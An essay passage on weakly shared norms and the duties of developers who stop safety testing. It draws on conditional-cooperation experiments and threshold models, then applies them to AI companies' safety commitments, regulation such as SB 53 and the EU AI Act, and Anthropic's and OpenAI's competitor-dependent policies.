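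But the complaint is against D. A haulage company might lose contracts because its rivals make their drivers work through the night and it doesn't. It could justifiably stop lending those rivals its spare lorries and report them to their customers, but it couldn't justifiably send its own exhausted drivers out on the road, because the people they might run over have taken no advantage of it. Like those people, A's users could be harmed even though they have taken no advantage of A.

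If A secretly skipped the tests, it would arguably become an exploiter itself, because its users can't see the faults in its product and A would profit from that.

The idea of becoming prey also fits a person better than a firm. Hobbes lets people hold back from acting on the laws of nature because those laws exist to preserve their lives, and a company has no life of that kind. Its losses fall on its owners, who may have other investments, and on its staff, who may find other jobs. Ruin would still be a disaster for several people if A is a family business with the family's savings in it. But A can leave the trade, whereas a person in Hobbes's state of nature has nowhere safer to go.

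The argument from exploitation is much stronger when restraint mainly benefits rivals. Suppose the five developers have a custom that nobody releases a product until the slowest of them has finished testing, so that none feels a need to hurry. If D starts releasing early, A's users gain nothing from A waiting after its own tests are done, and A loses more customers to D with each extra month. A may fairly release its product as soon as it has tested it.

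So the need for assurance depends on who benefits from the restraint as well as on how much a developer gives up. A developer can demand assurance from its rivals before restraining itself for their benefit, but it can't wait for that assurance before protecting its users.

### Experiments on conditional cooperation

Many people cooperate only if others do. Economists call them conditional cooperators and usually identify them with a method from *Are People Conditionally Cooperative?* (2001), by Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr. The researchers put 44 participants into groups of four and gave each person 20 tokens to keep or contribute to a common project. Each contributed token paid 0.4 to each of the four members, so the contributor lost 0.6 while the group as a whole gained 0.6.

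Each participant first decided how much to contribute without knowing what the others would do. They then filled in a table with how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the other three. In each group, one randomly chosen member's table determined that member's actual contribution, so everyone had a reason to fill it in honestly.

Half of the participants were conditional cooperators, who gave more as the others gave more. About 30% were free riders, who gave nothing whatever the others did, and about 14% raised their contributions up to a point and then lowered them. In 2018 Christian Thöni and Stefan Volk reviewed 17 studies that used the same method and had more than 7,000 participants in total. About three fifths were conditional cooperators and a fifth were free riders, so the original study's small sample was not misleading.

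The conditional cooperators in the 2001 experiment tended to give a little less than the others' average, which can be enough to make cooperation collapse. If each member of a group gives four fifths of the others' average from the previous round, contributions that start at 20 tokens fall below 7 after five more rounds. Free riders speed up the fall. This fits what *The Rules We Live By* reports about repeated experiments, where people cooperate a great deal at first and stop quickly once some defect.

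These results don't show why people match one another. They may think it fair, dislike being taken advantage of, or take other people's choices as a clue to how the game works. Maxwell Burton-Chellew and two colleagues reported in 2016 that many people also raise their contributions when playing with computers, which can't benefit from them. Some apparent conditional cooperation is therefore probably confusion.

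Bicchieri suggests a way to distinguish benevolence from norm-following in people who cooperate when they expect others to. Suppose they learn that the next player must do the opposite of whatever they do. A benevolent person should still cooperate, provided the resulting loss isn't too great. Someone who was only following a norm of cooperation would see no reason to. Similarly, one could ask A whether it would rather be the only developer that tests or the only one that skips testing.

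Bicchieri and Erte Xiao (2009), in *Do the Right Thing: But Only if Others Do So*, examined what happens when people approve of one thing and do another. They used the dictator game, in which one player divides money and the other has to accept the result. Before choosing, dictators learned what most earlier dictators had done, what most thought a dictator ought to do, or both. When the two conflicted, dictators' choices followed what they expected others to do. Their beliefs about what others approved of had no significant further effect.

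If this holds for companies, D and E can't keep the norm going by praising it after they stop testing. D's test results would also reassure B more than D's speeches would.

Some rule-following does not depend on others. In *Why People Follow Rules* (2025), Gächter, Lucas Molleman and Daniele Nosenzo report online experiments with 14,034 participants. In the basic version, people acted alone and anonymously, and could earn more by breaking an arbitrary rule without hurting anyone. Between 55% and 70% still obeyed it. The paper attributes their obedience to social expectations and respect for rules in themselves, and treats incentives and concern for other people as motives that can add to these.

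These findings don't establish what anyone has a duty to do. If three fifths of people contribute less when others do, A can use that to predict how its rivals will behave, but a majority can be wrong. Most people obeyed a pointless rule, but that doesn't mean they had a duty to obey it. In the contribution experiments, when someone gave nothing, the only people who lost out were the other players, who could have given nothing too. The players had no customers, unlike a company that sells heaters to the public. The experiments are therefore a much closer model of what the developers owe one another than of what they owe their users.

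### How a norm collapses

In 1969 a blow from a stick fractured the skull of Ted Green, who played ice hockey for the Boston Bruins. Another player told *Newsweek* that it was foolish not to wear a helmet, but that he didn't wear one because the other players didn't. He said they would all wear them without complaint if the league made them. The economist Thomas Schelling started from this example in a 1973 paper on choices whose value depends on how many people make them. The National Hockey League began to require helmets in 1979, but only for new players.

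The player's remark fits either of Sen's two problems. If he would have willingly kept his helmet on once everyone wore one, the league could have required helmets for a season and then dropped the rule. If he would have taken it off again for a small advantage over his opponents, the league had to keep the rule. His position was easier than a developer's in one respect, because a player without a helmet mostly endangers himself.

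In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed that a small difference in who makes up a group can greatly change what the group does. In his example, each person in a crowd of 100 will join a riot once a certain number of others have joined. If these thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each number, the first person starts, the second follows, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, only the first person riots. A newspaper would describe the two crowds very differently, although 99 of their 100 members are the same.

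The same reasoning applies to the developers. Suppose A tests whatever the others do, B tests only if at least one other developer does, C if at least two others do, D if at least three others do, and E only if all four others do. When all five are testing, all their conditions are met. If A stops for good, each remaining developer has only three others testing. E needs four, so it stops. That leaves D with two others when it needs three, so D stops next, followed by C and then B. The table shows what happens if any one of them stops for good.

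| Who stops first | Who then stops, in order | Who still tests |
|---|---|---|
| A (needs no others) | E, D, C, B | Nobody |
| B (needs one) | E, D, C | A |
| C (needs two) | E, D | A and B |
| D (needs three) | E | A, B and C |
| E (needs four) | Nobody | A, B, C and D |

The fourth row could explain how the trade reached its present state. D may have stopped testing to save money, and E may have stopped because D did. If so, A, B and C can go on testing indefinitely, and persuading D to resume would be enough to bring E back too.

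A temporary lapse does much less damage than a permanent one. If A misses a year because of a fire and then returns, E may stop for a while, but the other three keep going and E soon has four others following the norm again. If A intends to come back, it therefore has a reason to explain why it stopped.

The same five attitudes can also produce different outcomes depending only on where the group starts. Suppose B needed two others instead of one. If all five had always tested, they would carry on. If none had ever tested, A would start, but B would wait for a second developer, and testing would spread no further. An outsider might wrongly conclude that only the first group cared about safety.

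Real thresholds are less tidy than this, because people can change their minds and they respond to how many others they think are complying. Bicchieri suggests in a footnote that norms about private behaviour may last longer than others because nobody sees the breaches, and may then decay very quickly once people learn how common the breaches are. If E had skipped its tests in secret for years, the others would have kept testing until somebody found out. The discovery could then damage the norm more than an open departure would, because each of the others would also wonder whether the rest were secretly skipping tests.

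### Whether influence adds to a developer's duty

If A's departure would make four other developers stop testing, A seems to have a further reason to stay. In the earlier accident example, each developer that tests prevents an expected 0.015 accidents, so by keeping the other four testing, A prevents another 0.06. After D and E have left, A keeps only B and C testing, which prevents another 0.03.

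This reason can conflict with the argument from assurance. The less reliable A's rivals are, the less assurance A has, but unreliable rivals may also be the ones whose compliance depends on A's example. If a developer says it can't be expected to test while the others are wavering, its own testing may be why they haven't stopped.

One objection is that B, C, D and E make their own decisions. If A leaves and E then skips its tests, E's users have a complaint against E, and A is not to blame for E's accidents in the way that E is. But a foreseeable effect of A's choice still matters when it also depends on someone else's choice. Parents have a reason not to swear in front of a toddler, for example, because the toddler may copy them. So if A has any reason to prevent accidents, it should give some weight to those it could prevent by setting an example.

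Fairness is a more serious worry. In the table, A has the most influence because it is the most dependable, and E, which stops at the first excuse, has none. The extra duty would therefore be greatest for the developer that had behaved best, and a company could reduce its own duty by becoming known as unreliable. This is a good reason to limit how much A must sacrifice for the sake of its influence, but not to ignore that influence.

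A also has more freedom in how it meets this duty. It can replace the customary tests with its own equally good method and publish the method and results, so that E still counts it as a developer that tests. But publishing can't replace looking for faults.

A developer's influence on others also matters when nobody has started following the norm. Suppose A and one other developer have the payoffs of Bicchieri's prisoner's dilemma, and the other will decide after seeing what A does. If the other tests with probability p when A tests and with probability q when A skips, A's expected payoff is 3p from testing and 1 + 3q from skipping. Even a selfish developer therefore does better by testing if p exceeds q by more than 1/3.

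People sometimes reason like this even when they have no influence. Hammond discusses what the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky called quasi-magical thinking, in which people act as if their own choice affected other people's, although they don't really believe it does. Someone might vote, for example, thinking that if they do, people like them will too. Hammond shows that such "rational folly" can sustain cooperation if enough people are prone to it. But this gives A no extra reason to test as an example to its rivals if they will never find out whether it did.

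### Mistaken pessimism

In the early 1970s, a researcher surveyed landlords in Oregon about whether they would rent to an unmarried couple. According to *The Rules We Live By*, all of them said yes, but they estimated that only half of other landlords would. People who give blood for free make a similar mistake, typically expecting others to give only for money.

Developers could misjudge each other in the same way. Suppose all five would test if at least two others did, but nobody tests because each thinks the others are unwilling. Whether A's false belief about its rivals excuses it depends first on which tests it skipped. A owes its users the tests for ordinary faults even if its rivals really are unwilling, so merely believing that they are can't excuse skipping those tests.

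The belief can excuse A from tasks that need the others' help if it was reasonable, as it would be if A had asked the other four and they had refused. If A never asked, the excuse is much weaker, because asking takes little effort and the answer may be valuable. In the assurance problem with payoffs of 4, 0, 3 and 2, suppose A thinks the other developer is equally likely to be willing or unwilling. Without asking, A does best to skip the tests, with an expected payoff of 2.5. If A could first learn whether the other developer was willing, it would test with a willing partner and get 4, or skip and get 2, for an average of 3. A should therefore be ready to give up as much as 0.5 to find out.

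But the other developer may not tell the truth. The game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990 that in a game like this, a player who intends to defect still gains if the other complies. Here, a developer that skips the tests earns 3 if A runs them and only 2 if A doesn't, so it has a reason to promise that it will test even if it doesn't intend to. A needs evidence that is harder to fake than a promise, such as a paid booking at the shared laboratory. A could also run the first month of a joint test and continue only if the others have done the same, which would limit its losses.

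A should be suspicious of its own pessimism too. Hobbes says that nobody is a fit arbitrator in their own cause, and a developer that saves millions by deciding that its rivals are unreliable is judging its own cause. A can check for bias by asking whether it would accept the same kind of evidence if it pointed the other way, for example whether a single rumour that B had resumed testing would convince it as readily as a single rumour that B had stopped.

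Pessimism can also be self-fulfilling. Suppose A stops testing because it expects B to stop, and B, which would keep testing only if at least one other developer did, then stops too. A may feel that events have proved it right, but B would have kept testing if A had.

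## Norms that organisations only weakly share

The five developers started with a norm that all of them accepted, followed and understood in the same way. This is rare in real trades. A weakly shared norm is one that only some members of the relevant group accept, follow, or understand in the same way. A norm can be weak in several ways, and each undermines a different reason for following it, so a weakly shared norm does not simply bind everybody a little less.

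### Four kinds of weakness

Suppose only A and B have ever thought that developers ought to test, and C, D and E see testing as A and B's private habit. This mainly affects duties that depend on acceptance. Two supporters out of five hardly amount to the general acceptance Scanlon's principle requires, and on Valentini's theory there may be no norm at all. C has never demanded that anyone test, so A can't use Monti's argument to hold C to its own past demands.

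In another trade, all five developers sincerely think they ought to test, but only A and B do. This weakens the duties that depend on compliance. With only one other developer to share the laboratory, A could leave without being unfair to B. The misuse tests do no good, because a criminal can choose one of the three untested products. But C, D and E are failing by their own standards, so A should find it easier to persuade them to test than if they had never accepted the norm.

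All five developers may also say that they test but mean different things by it. For example, A and B might look for every serious fault, C and D only for faults that cause fires or electric shocks, and E only for fire risks. It is then hard to say what anyone's fair share of the work is, and E can deny having broken any rule. But all five look for fire risks, so that part of the norm is fully shared, and a developer that stopped looking for them could not claim that the rule was unclear.

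Even if the five agree on the rule and all claim to follow it, they may keep their laboratories closed, which weakens assurance because nobody can check. Suppose A thinks there is a 60% chance that any given rival really runs the misuse tests, independently of the others. The chance that all four do is then 13%. This makes A's misuse tests worth 13% of 1.5 points, or about 0.19, which is still more than the 0.1 points A gives up by running them in the earlier example. If A's confidence in each rival fell below about 51%, the tests would no longer be worth running.

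A has much the same duty to look for ordinary faults in its own product in all four trades, but it may have to find a cheaper way to look for them when few others share the laboratory.

### Who belongs to the group

How weak a norm seems also depends on which developers are counted. Suppose A, B and C test, D and E don't, and five foreign developers, F to J, sell similar products and never have. Sixty per cent of the first five follow the norm, but only 30% of all ten do. A developer that wants to stop testing can make the norm look weaker by widening the group, while someone who objects can count only the firms that already comply.

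One way to settle who belongs to the group is to look at the reason for the duty. If the misuse tests are meant to keep criminals from finding a product that is easy to misuse, the group includes every developer whose product they could use, wherever that developer is based. If the reason is fairness, the group includes only developers that benefit from the others' restraint, so F may not belong if it sells in a country where nobody has heard of A. A developer's duty not to endanger its own users doesn't depend on belonging to any group.

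In one sense, F can clearly breach a norm it never accepted, just as a tourist can jump a queue without knowing that there is one, but this doesn't settle whether F does anything wrong. Gilbert and Monti would probably say that F owes the other developers nothing, because it has neither committed itself with them nor demanded tests of them. Valentini might compare F to the visitor in the Hindu temple, at least if it does business among people who support the norm. If F has profited from customers' trust in the trade, Simmons could say that it has accepted a benefit, but Tosi would ask whether the scheme had any way of admitting newcomers. F can therefore reasonably answer the charge of letting rivals down by saying that it never agreed to the norm, but that doesn't answer the complaint of a user whom its product has burned.

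### How far AI developers share the norm

Before releasing an advanced AI model, a developer can test whether it would help someone make a biological weapon or attack computer networks, and whether it deceives the people overseeing it. Many companies have publicly accepted that they should run tests of this kind. Fifteen made voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023, including one to have people inside and outside the company try to make its models misbehave, and Apple joined them in 2024. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish policies for evaluating severe risks, and four more joined later. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published such a policy by December 2025. Nine of the twelve covered when to run evaluations, and nine set conditions for halting a release.

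Compliance is more uneven. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the sixteen companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators of whether they had met the commitments, using public evidence up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their testing had covered all the risks named in the commitments. The scores measure disclosure, so a company would get no credit for testing it kept private.

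The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) has more recent evidence, up to 3 June 2026. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, examined nine developers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI; the Chinese companies Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai; and the French company Mistral.

| What the developer has publicly shown | Developers out of nine |
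|---|---|
| A published safety framework | 5 |
| Results of tests for dangerous abilities in its main model | 5 |
| Results of tests of that model's ability to do AI research | 4 |
| Testing by outsiders before release | 4 |
| Controlled trials of how far that model helps people cause harm | 0 |
| Independent review of its own safety evaluations | 0 |

The same five developers appear in the first two rows, and all of them are American or, in Google DeepMind's case, American-owned. The Future of Life Institute points out that voluntary commitments are common in the United States, whereas Chinese companies tend to look to official standards and draft laws. A missing policy is therefore weaker evidence of indifference at a Chinese company than at an American one.

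Even companies that have accepted the norm sometimes publish their results late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a safety report and published one in mid-April. Critics told Fortune (2025) that releasing the model without a report broke Google's promises to the US government and at an international summit. That July, xAI released Grok 4 without a report. According to Fortune (2025), xAI said it had run internal evaluations but gave no details. xAI published a report in August. By April 2026 xAI was doing better, and its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assessed both malicious use and loss of control.

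### What counts as a test, and as a release

The companies also mean different things by testing. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's policy covered five kinds of danger, including manipulation and misaligned goals. Meta's covered two, cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons, and Cohere's dealt largely with malware, child exploitation and discriminatory outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that such policies also differ in how they define levels of risk and how often they call for tests.

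D's idea of calling its product a "trial version" has close parallels. In August 2025 xAI adopted a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that had scored 71.9% on the test. Drew reported this as a violation in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*. According to Gallagher in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, xAI said the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher, who writes for a watchdog group, replies that losing control of a model is arguably a greater risk when it acts on its own, as coding models often do.

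Google's policy called for new evaluations after a material increase in performance. In February 2026 the company updated a reasoning mode called Deep Think, which then scored 84.6% on an abstract reasoning test. The standard version had scored 31.1%. Google first told Gallagher's group that the evaluations of the older model still applied, and later that it had run additional ones. The same month, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classed as highly capable in cybersecurity. Critics said OpenAI's own policy therefore required safeguards against misaligned behaviour. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that these were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which its tests suggested it could not. The company has also said that it has no definitive way to measure that ability.

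In each case the company could say that it had followed its rule as it understood it. Some of these interpretations are strained, but nobody outside the companies had the authority to reject them before release. I think this is the norm's greatest weakness in AI. Most leading developers accept that they should test for dangerous abilities and publish something about the results, but none of the nine lets independent experts review its evaluations. Outside testers give only partial assurance, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind have the final say over what their own reports include about the testers' findings.

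The rules also change over time. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced 710 commitments through successive versions of seven developers' safety policies. Of 306 significant changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened or removed the commitment or moved it to another document. Where a developer published its own account of a revision, the account omitted 30% of the significant changes and indicated another 34% only in general terms. For example, Google DeepMind dropped the figure "2x" from a threshold for how much a model speeds up AI research, while announcing that it had sharpened its thresholds. The exact percentages are uncertain because language models did much of the classification and no second person classified the changes independently. The overall direction is less uncertain, since two other language models that reclassified a sample also labelled over three quarters of its changes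 as weakening.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted a meeting that ended with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that developers promised to disclose their systems' known risks, help qualified independent experts evaluate the systems, and build in ways to shut them down. Signatories also agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the French government's announcement set out no timetable or penalties.

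NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026) quotes Macron as writing afterwards that he had secured commitments "from everyone", but this can only mean everyone who took part. Libnanews reports that the French presidency announced the signatures of seven companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Neither Libnanews nor ABC Color names Google or Meta among them. Leaders of eight other countries, including Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, joined Macron. The US Treasury secretary also attended, but ABC Color's list of participants does not include China.

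Whether a company signed the call is a poor guide to whether it tests. Mistral signed, but five months earlier the institute's researchers had found no public test results from it on dangerous abilities. Google, which neither report names as a signatory, does publish such results. Still, a company that signs, as Mistral did, can no longer claim in its defence that it never accepted the norm.

### From custom to law

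Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (July 2026) described a voluntary system that was eroding before governments had a durable replacement for it. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, is a partial replacement. According to the text reproduced in *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a collection of safety rules, the law includes a finding that the major developers had already made safety frameworks "an industry best practice" but that not all of them reported enough. The legislature was in effect responding to a weakly shared norm. Large developers must now publish a framework and comply with it. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and say how far outsiders took part. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The maximum penalty is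 $1 million per violation, according to the National Law Review.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 have similar requirements, and SB 315 will also require an annual audit by an outside firm from 2028. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them for systemic risks. A voluntary code explains how to comply, and its signatories must normally let independent experts assess their models. By December 2025, the signatories included Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI, but not Meta. The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act against providers of these models since August 2026, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (The Next Web, August 2026).

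A developer covered by these laws can't defend its silence by saying that few others publish their results. The laws also give careful developers some assurance about their rivals, at least where the penalty is large enough to matter. But SB 53 mostly holds a company to whatever its own framework contains. Custom and the company's judgement still largely determine which dangers to test for, how thoroughly, and what result should stop a release. The policy analyst Dean Ball sees this flexibility as a possible strength, because the technology changes faster than legislators can write standards. That is a good reason to keep test procedures out of statute, but it doesn't explain why a company should be the only judge of whether it has followed its own procedures.

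### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Companies that make DNA to order have had a partly shared norm for longer. In 2009 several of them founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members check whether an order matches the DNA of a dangerous organism and whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. The consortium has estimated that its members have about 80% of the world's gene-synthesis capacity. This norm is strong compared with those in AI testing, because the members follow a common written protocol.

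The companies outside it still matter because screening, much like the developers' misuse tests, fully protects the public only if nearly everyone does it. Companies that screen also bear a cost that rivals avoid by not screening. Software can compare the sequences, but experts have to examine the orders it flags, and their time has not become cheaper as quickly as DNA has. Screening therefore tends to take up a growing share of a company's costs.

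Governments have moved slowly towards requiring screening. The United States issued voluntary guidance in 2010. In 2024 the White House published a framework under which federally funded researchers would have to buy from companies that screen, but a presidential order in May 2025 called for officials to revise or replace it. The European Commission proposed binding rules that December. So even a norm that covers most of a market may not spread to the rest by itself. A company that screens has in one sense done its part, but it also has good reason to support a law requiring its competitors to screen too.

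### What developers still owe when a norm is weak

The duty to take adequate care is the easiest to defend, since it does not depend on the norm. But a weak norm can make that duty harder to carry out, because when everyone tests differently, A has to find out for itself which methods work.

Developers also owe people the truth about their own practice. Silence about testing misleads most when some developers test and others don't, because customers may credit D with the care that A takes. It misleads fewer customers when no developer tests, since they may not expect testing, or when every developer does, since those who assume a product was tested are usually right. Even a sincere claim to have tested can mislead if "tested" means four months' work at A and a week's at E. A should therefore state what it looked for, in which version of the product, and whether anyone else checked the results.

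This takes little effort compared with testing, so it is hard to see how a rival's dishonesty could excuse A from it. Some details have to stay secret, such as how a company protects its models from thieves. But Wang and colleagues found that, for each security practice they looked for, at least one company had published something, which suggests that most of the others could say more. Zhu recommends that a developer list every significant change to its commitments and say whether it strengthens or weakens them. That seems a fair minimum, since people who relied on the old promise need to know that it no longer holds.

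When only A and B test their products for months, fairness requires less of C, but C still shouldn't advertise that "products like ours undergo months of testing."

The last duty is to make the norm stronger. In *Collectives' Duties and Collectivization Duties* (2013), the philosopher Stephanie Collins considers strangers on a beach who could save a drowning swimmer only by working together. She argues that each person has a duty to take steps towards forming a group that could carry out the rescue, adjusting those steps to how the others respond. The unorganised crowd can't have a duty, in her view, because it can't make decisions. If B answers A's draft rule on misuse tests, for example, they can work out how to check each other's results. If nobody answers, A may have to turn to customers, insurers or the government.

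In *Climate Change and the Moral Agent* (2013), Elizabeth Cripps argues that when collective action is missing, a person might do what a fair scheme would require of them, help the victims directly, or promote a scheme that works. She gives priority to promoting a scheme. That priority suits the misuse tests, which may achieve nothing if only one developer runs them, but it suits the accident tests poorly, because A can prevent those injuries now and its users have a claim to that protection.

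Simon Caney's *Climate Change and Non-Ideal Theory* (2016) distinguishes six responses to people who don't comply, including accepting a lower target, passing the duties on to others, letting unfair burdens fall on somebody, compromising other values, and getting more people to comply. The developers could lower their target by testing only for the most serious kinds of misuse, or A could pay for tests that D ought to run. Neither option is attractive if D can be persuaded to comply. Caney has also argued that people with the power to make others comply have a special responsibility to use it. On that view, a large customer that refuses to buy untested products may have a greater duty to uphold the norm than a small developer does, even though the customer makes nothing that needs testing.

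Critics may say that a company can discharge duties like these too easily, by sending a letter in support of a law, giving a speech about the need for standards, and carrying on as before. The record on SB 53 partly supports this worry. Anthropic supported the bill, while several industry groups opposed it or asked for amendments, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. But Gallagher reports that just before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate, much thinner framework to satisfy it and kept its detailed commitments in a voluntary policy. In February 2026 it dropped that policy's core commitment to pause if it could not meet its safety thresholds. One can defend a company for promising more voluntarily than it is willing to have courts enforce, but Anthropic's support for the bill did not show how much it would bind itself to do.

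The objection counts against letting lobbying replace the other duties, and against accepting a token effort as enough. Murphy's idea of a fair share suggests that A should put about as much into getting all five developers to run the misuse tests as it saves by dropping its own. A should also support rules that would burden it too, since a company that backs only the rules it already meets may mainly want to burden its rivals. And B has little reason to believe A's promises about a future scheme if A won't let anyone inspect the tests it runs today.

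## Commitments that depend on what competitors do

A developer can let its rivals know whether it will follow a norm by publicly announcing what it will do and under what conditions. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published safety policies in which some of their commitments depend on what their competitors do.

### Duties, policies and promises

"We will test if our competitors do" could describe a company's duty, policy or promise. The company has a conditional duty if it has to test only when its competitors do, which may be true whether or not it has ever said so. A conditional policy is the company's own plan, which it can change at any time. A conditional promise gives its recipient a claim on the company. If the competitors test, the company owes the recipient the tests, and only the recipient can release the company from that obligation.

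Neither a policy nor a promise can make an existing duty conditional. A driver who promises to stop at red lights if other drivers do must still stop when they don't. But a promise can create a new duty, such as a duty to use a particular laboratory if B does.

People who make conditional promises can often influence whether the condition is met. Suppose company A promises company B that it will test if B does, and then hires away all of B's test engineers. B can't test, so A doesn't have to. A has kept the letter of its promise, but B has a fair complaint. A could also promise to test if it sees evidence that B does, and then avoid looking for that evidence.

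### "I will if you will"

Suppose A and B each promise to test if the other does.

| | B tests | B does not test |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | Both keep their promises | B breaks its promise |
| A does not test | A breaks its promise | Both keep their promises |

The promises rule out only the outcomes in which one developer tests and the other doesn't. If neither tests, neither has broken its promise, and each can truthfully tell the public that it has committed to testing. Regan found the same gap in moral rules of this form.

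The gap can get wider with more developers. Suppose each of five developers promises to test if all four others do. There are 32 possible combinations of developers that test and developers that don't. Somebody breaks a promise only in the five combinations where exactly one developer fails to test. In the other 27, including the one where nobody tests, all five keep their word. If each instead promises to test if at least two others do, they all keep their word only in the seven combinations where everybody tests, nobody tests, or exactly one developer tests. The lower threshold removes most of the combinations in which all five keep their word but some don't test, though it still leaves the worst one, in which nobody tests.

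One remedy is to make the promise depend on something people can do before anyone has to test. The five could each sign a statement that reads, "I will test from 1 June if at least three of us have signed by 1 May." If three sign by then, every signatory has to test, whatever the others do next. Many treaties work this way. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited greenhouse gas emissions, could take effect only after at least 55 countries had ratified it, including enough industrialised countries to account for at least 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. It took effect in 2005.

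The number of competitors that must also pause matters a great deal, because a company that offers to pause only if every competitor does gives each one a veto. Similarly, the treaty banning all nuclear tests opened for signature in 1996 and still isn't in force, because 44 named countries must all ratify it and several have not.

### Anthropic's policy

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for preventing catastrophes, in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research organisation, the first version set out which safeguards each level of AI capability would require. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. In the May 2025 version, Anthropic said that if a model needed safeguards that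 the company could not supply, even temporarily, it would replace the model with a less capable one or delete the model's weights, the numbers set by training. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable.

On 24 February 2026 the company replaced these commitments, citing a collective action problem. The argument in version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) runs roughly as follows:

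1. The risk of an AI catastrophe depends on what many developers do, and what matters to society is the total risk.
2. If one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on without strong ones, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.
3. Responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research and benefit the public.
4. The world could therefore end up less safe, so Anthropic cannot commit to following its own recommendations for the industry unilaterally.

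Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

The second and third steps are predictions that a company has an interest in believing. Like A's worry about losing its users to more dangerous rivals, they hold only if the rivals gain enough from the pause and are dangerous enough. Even if the predictions are right, they support a narrower change than the one Anthropic made, because a developer that thinks a pause would do harm in certain circumstances can promise to pause in all others.

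The 2025 version already had an exception of this kind in a footnote. If another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, because it would add little to the total risk. It would then acknowledge the level of that risk and press the US government to act. Anthropic therefore overstates the contrast when it now describes the old policy as applying "without regard to" what other developers did. Still, competitors' behaviour could only release Anthropic from an existing commitment in 2025, whereas for the most advanced models it now largely determines whether Anthropic has a commitment to delay at all.

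The first step also omits the complaint that victims would have against Anthropic if one of its models helped somebody make a biological weapon, even if a pause would not have lowered the total risk. Whatever other companies do, Anthropic does expect to maintain or improve its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, and to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months.

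Appendix A contains the commitments that depend on competitors. The first two concern "highly capable" models. In the current version, this means roughly a model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or one reached when AI research done by AI has plausibly doubled the pace of progress. The three scenarios are:

1. Anthropic is in the lead. It has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one. It will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and deployment as needed until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
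2. Competitors have strong safety measures. Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or soon will, can make a strong argument of this kind. It will then match or exceed these competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can.
3. One competitor has a better safeguard. Anthropic has strong evidence that the safeguard is a significant improvement on its own and that it could adopt it at similar or lower cost. It will then make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

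Neither of the first two commitments covers a close race in which at least one leading competitor is careless. Anthropic's argument is about such races, so the omission is deliberate, but the public is in great danger during them.

The commitment that applies when Anthropic is in the lead is easier to end than to start. It starts only when Anthropic has clear evidence that no rival is close, and ends as soon as Anthropic stops believing its lead is significant. A pause also shrinks the lead. If Anthropic paused with a six-month lead and considered a lead of less than two months insignificant, a rival working at a steady pace would bring the commitment to an end after four months, however much safety work remained.

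In April 2026 Anthropic added that these commitments do not stop it from pausing in other circumstances, which it described as a clarification because it had always been free to pause (Anthropic 2026). In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, Anthropic says it "would strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer even in cases that the appendix does not cover. Every company is free to pause, so that freedom commits Anthropic to nothing. The promise to consider a pause adds a little, because Anthropic would break it by never discussing a pause, though not by discussing one and carrying on.

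A more useful check applies when Anthropic decides to go ahead partly because other companies' models are dangerous anyway. It must then publish how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', what good it expects to do by continuing, and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps oversee it, must both approve the risk report. These requirements don't oblige Anthropic to pause, but they make it harder to use competitors as an excuse without the public noticing.

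### OpenAI's framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tests its models for dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and improving AI itself. A model that reaches the "High" level in one of these areas needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them even during development.

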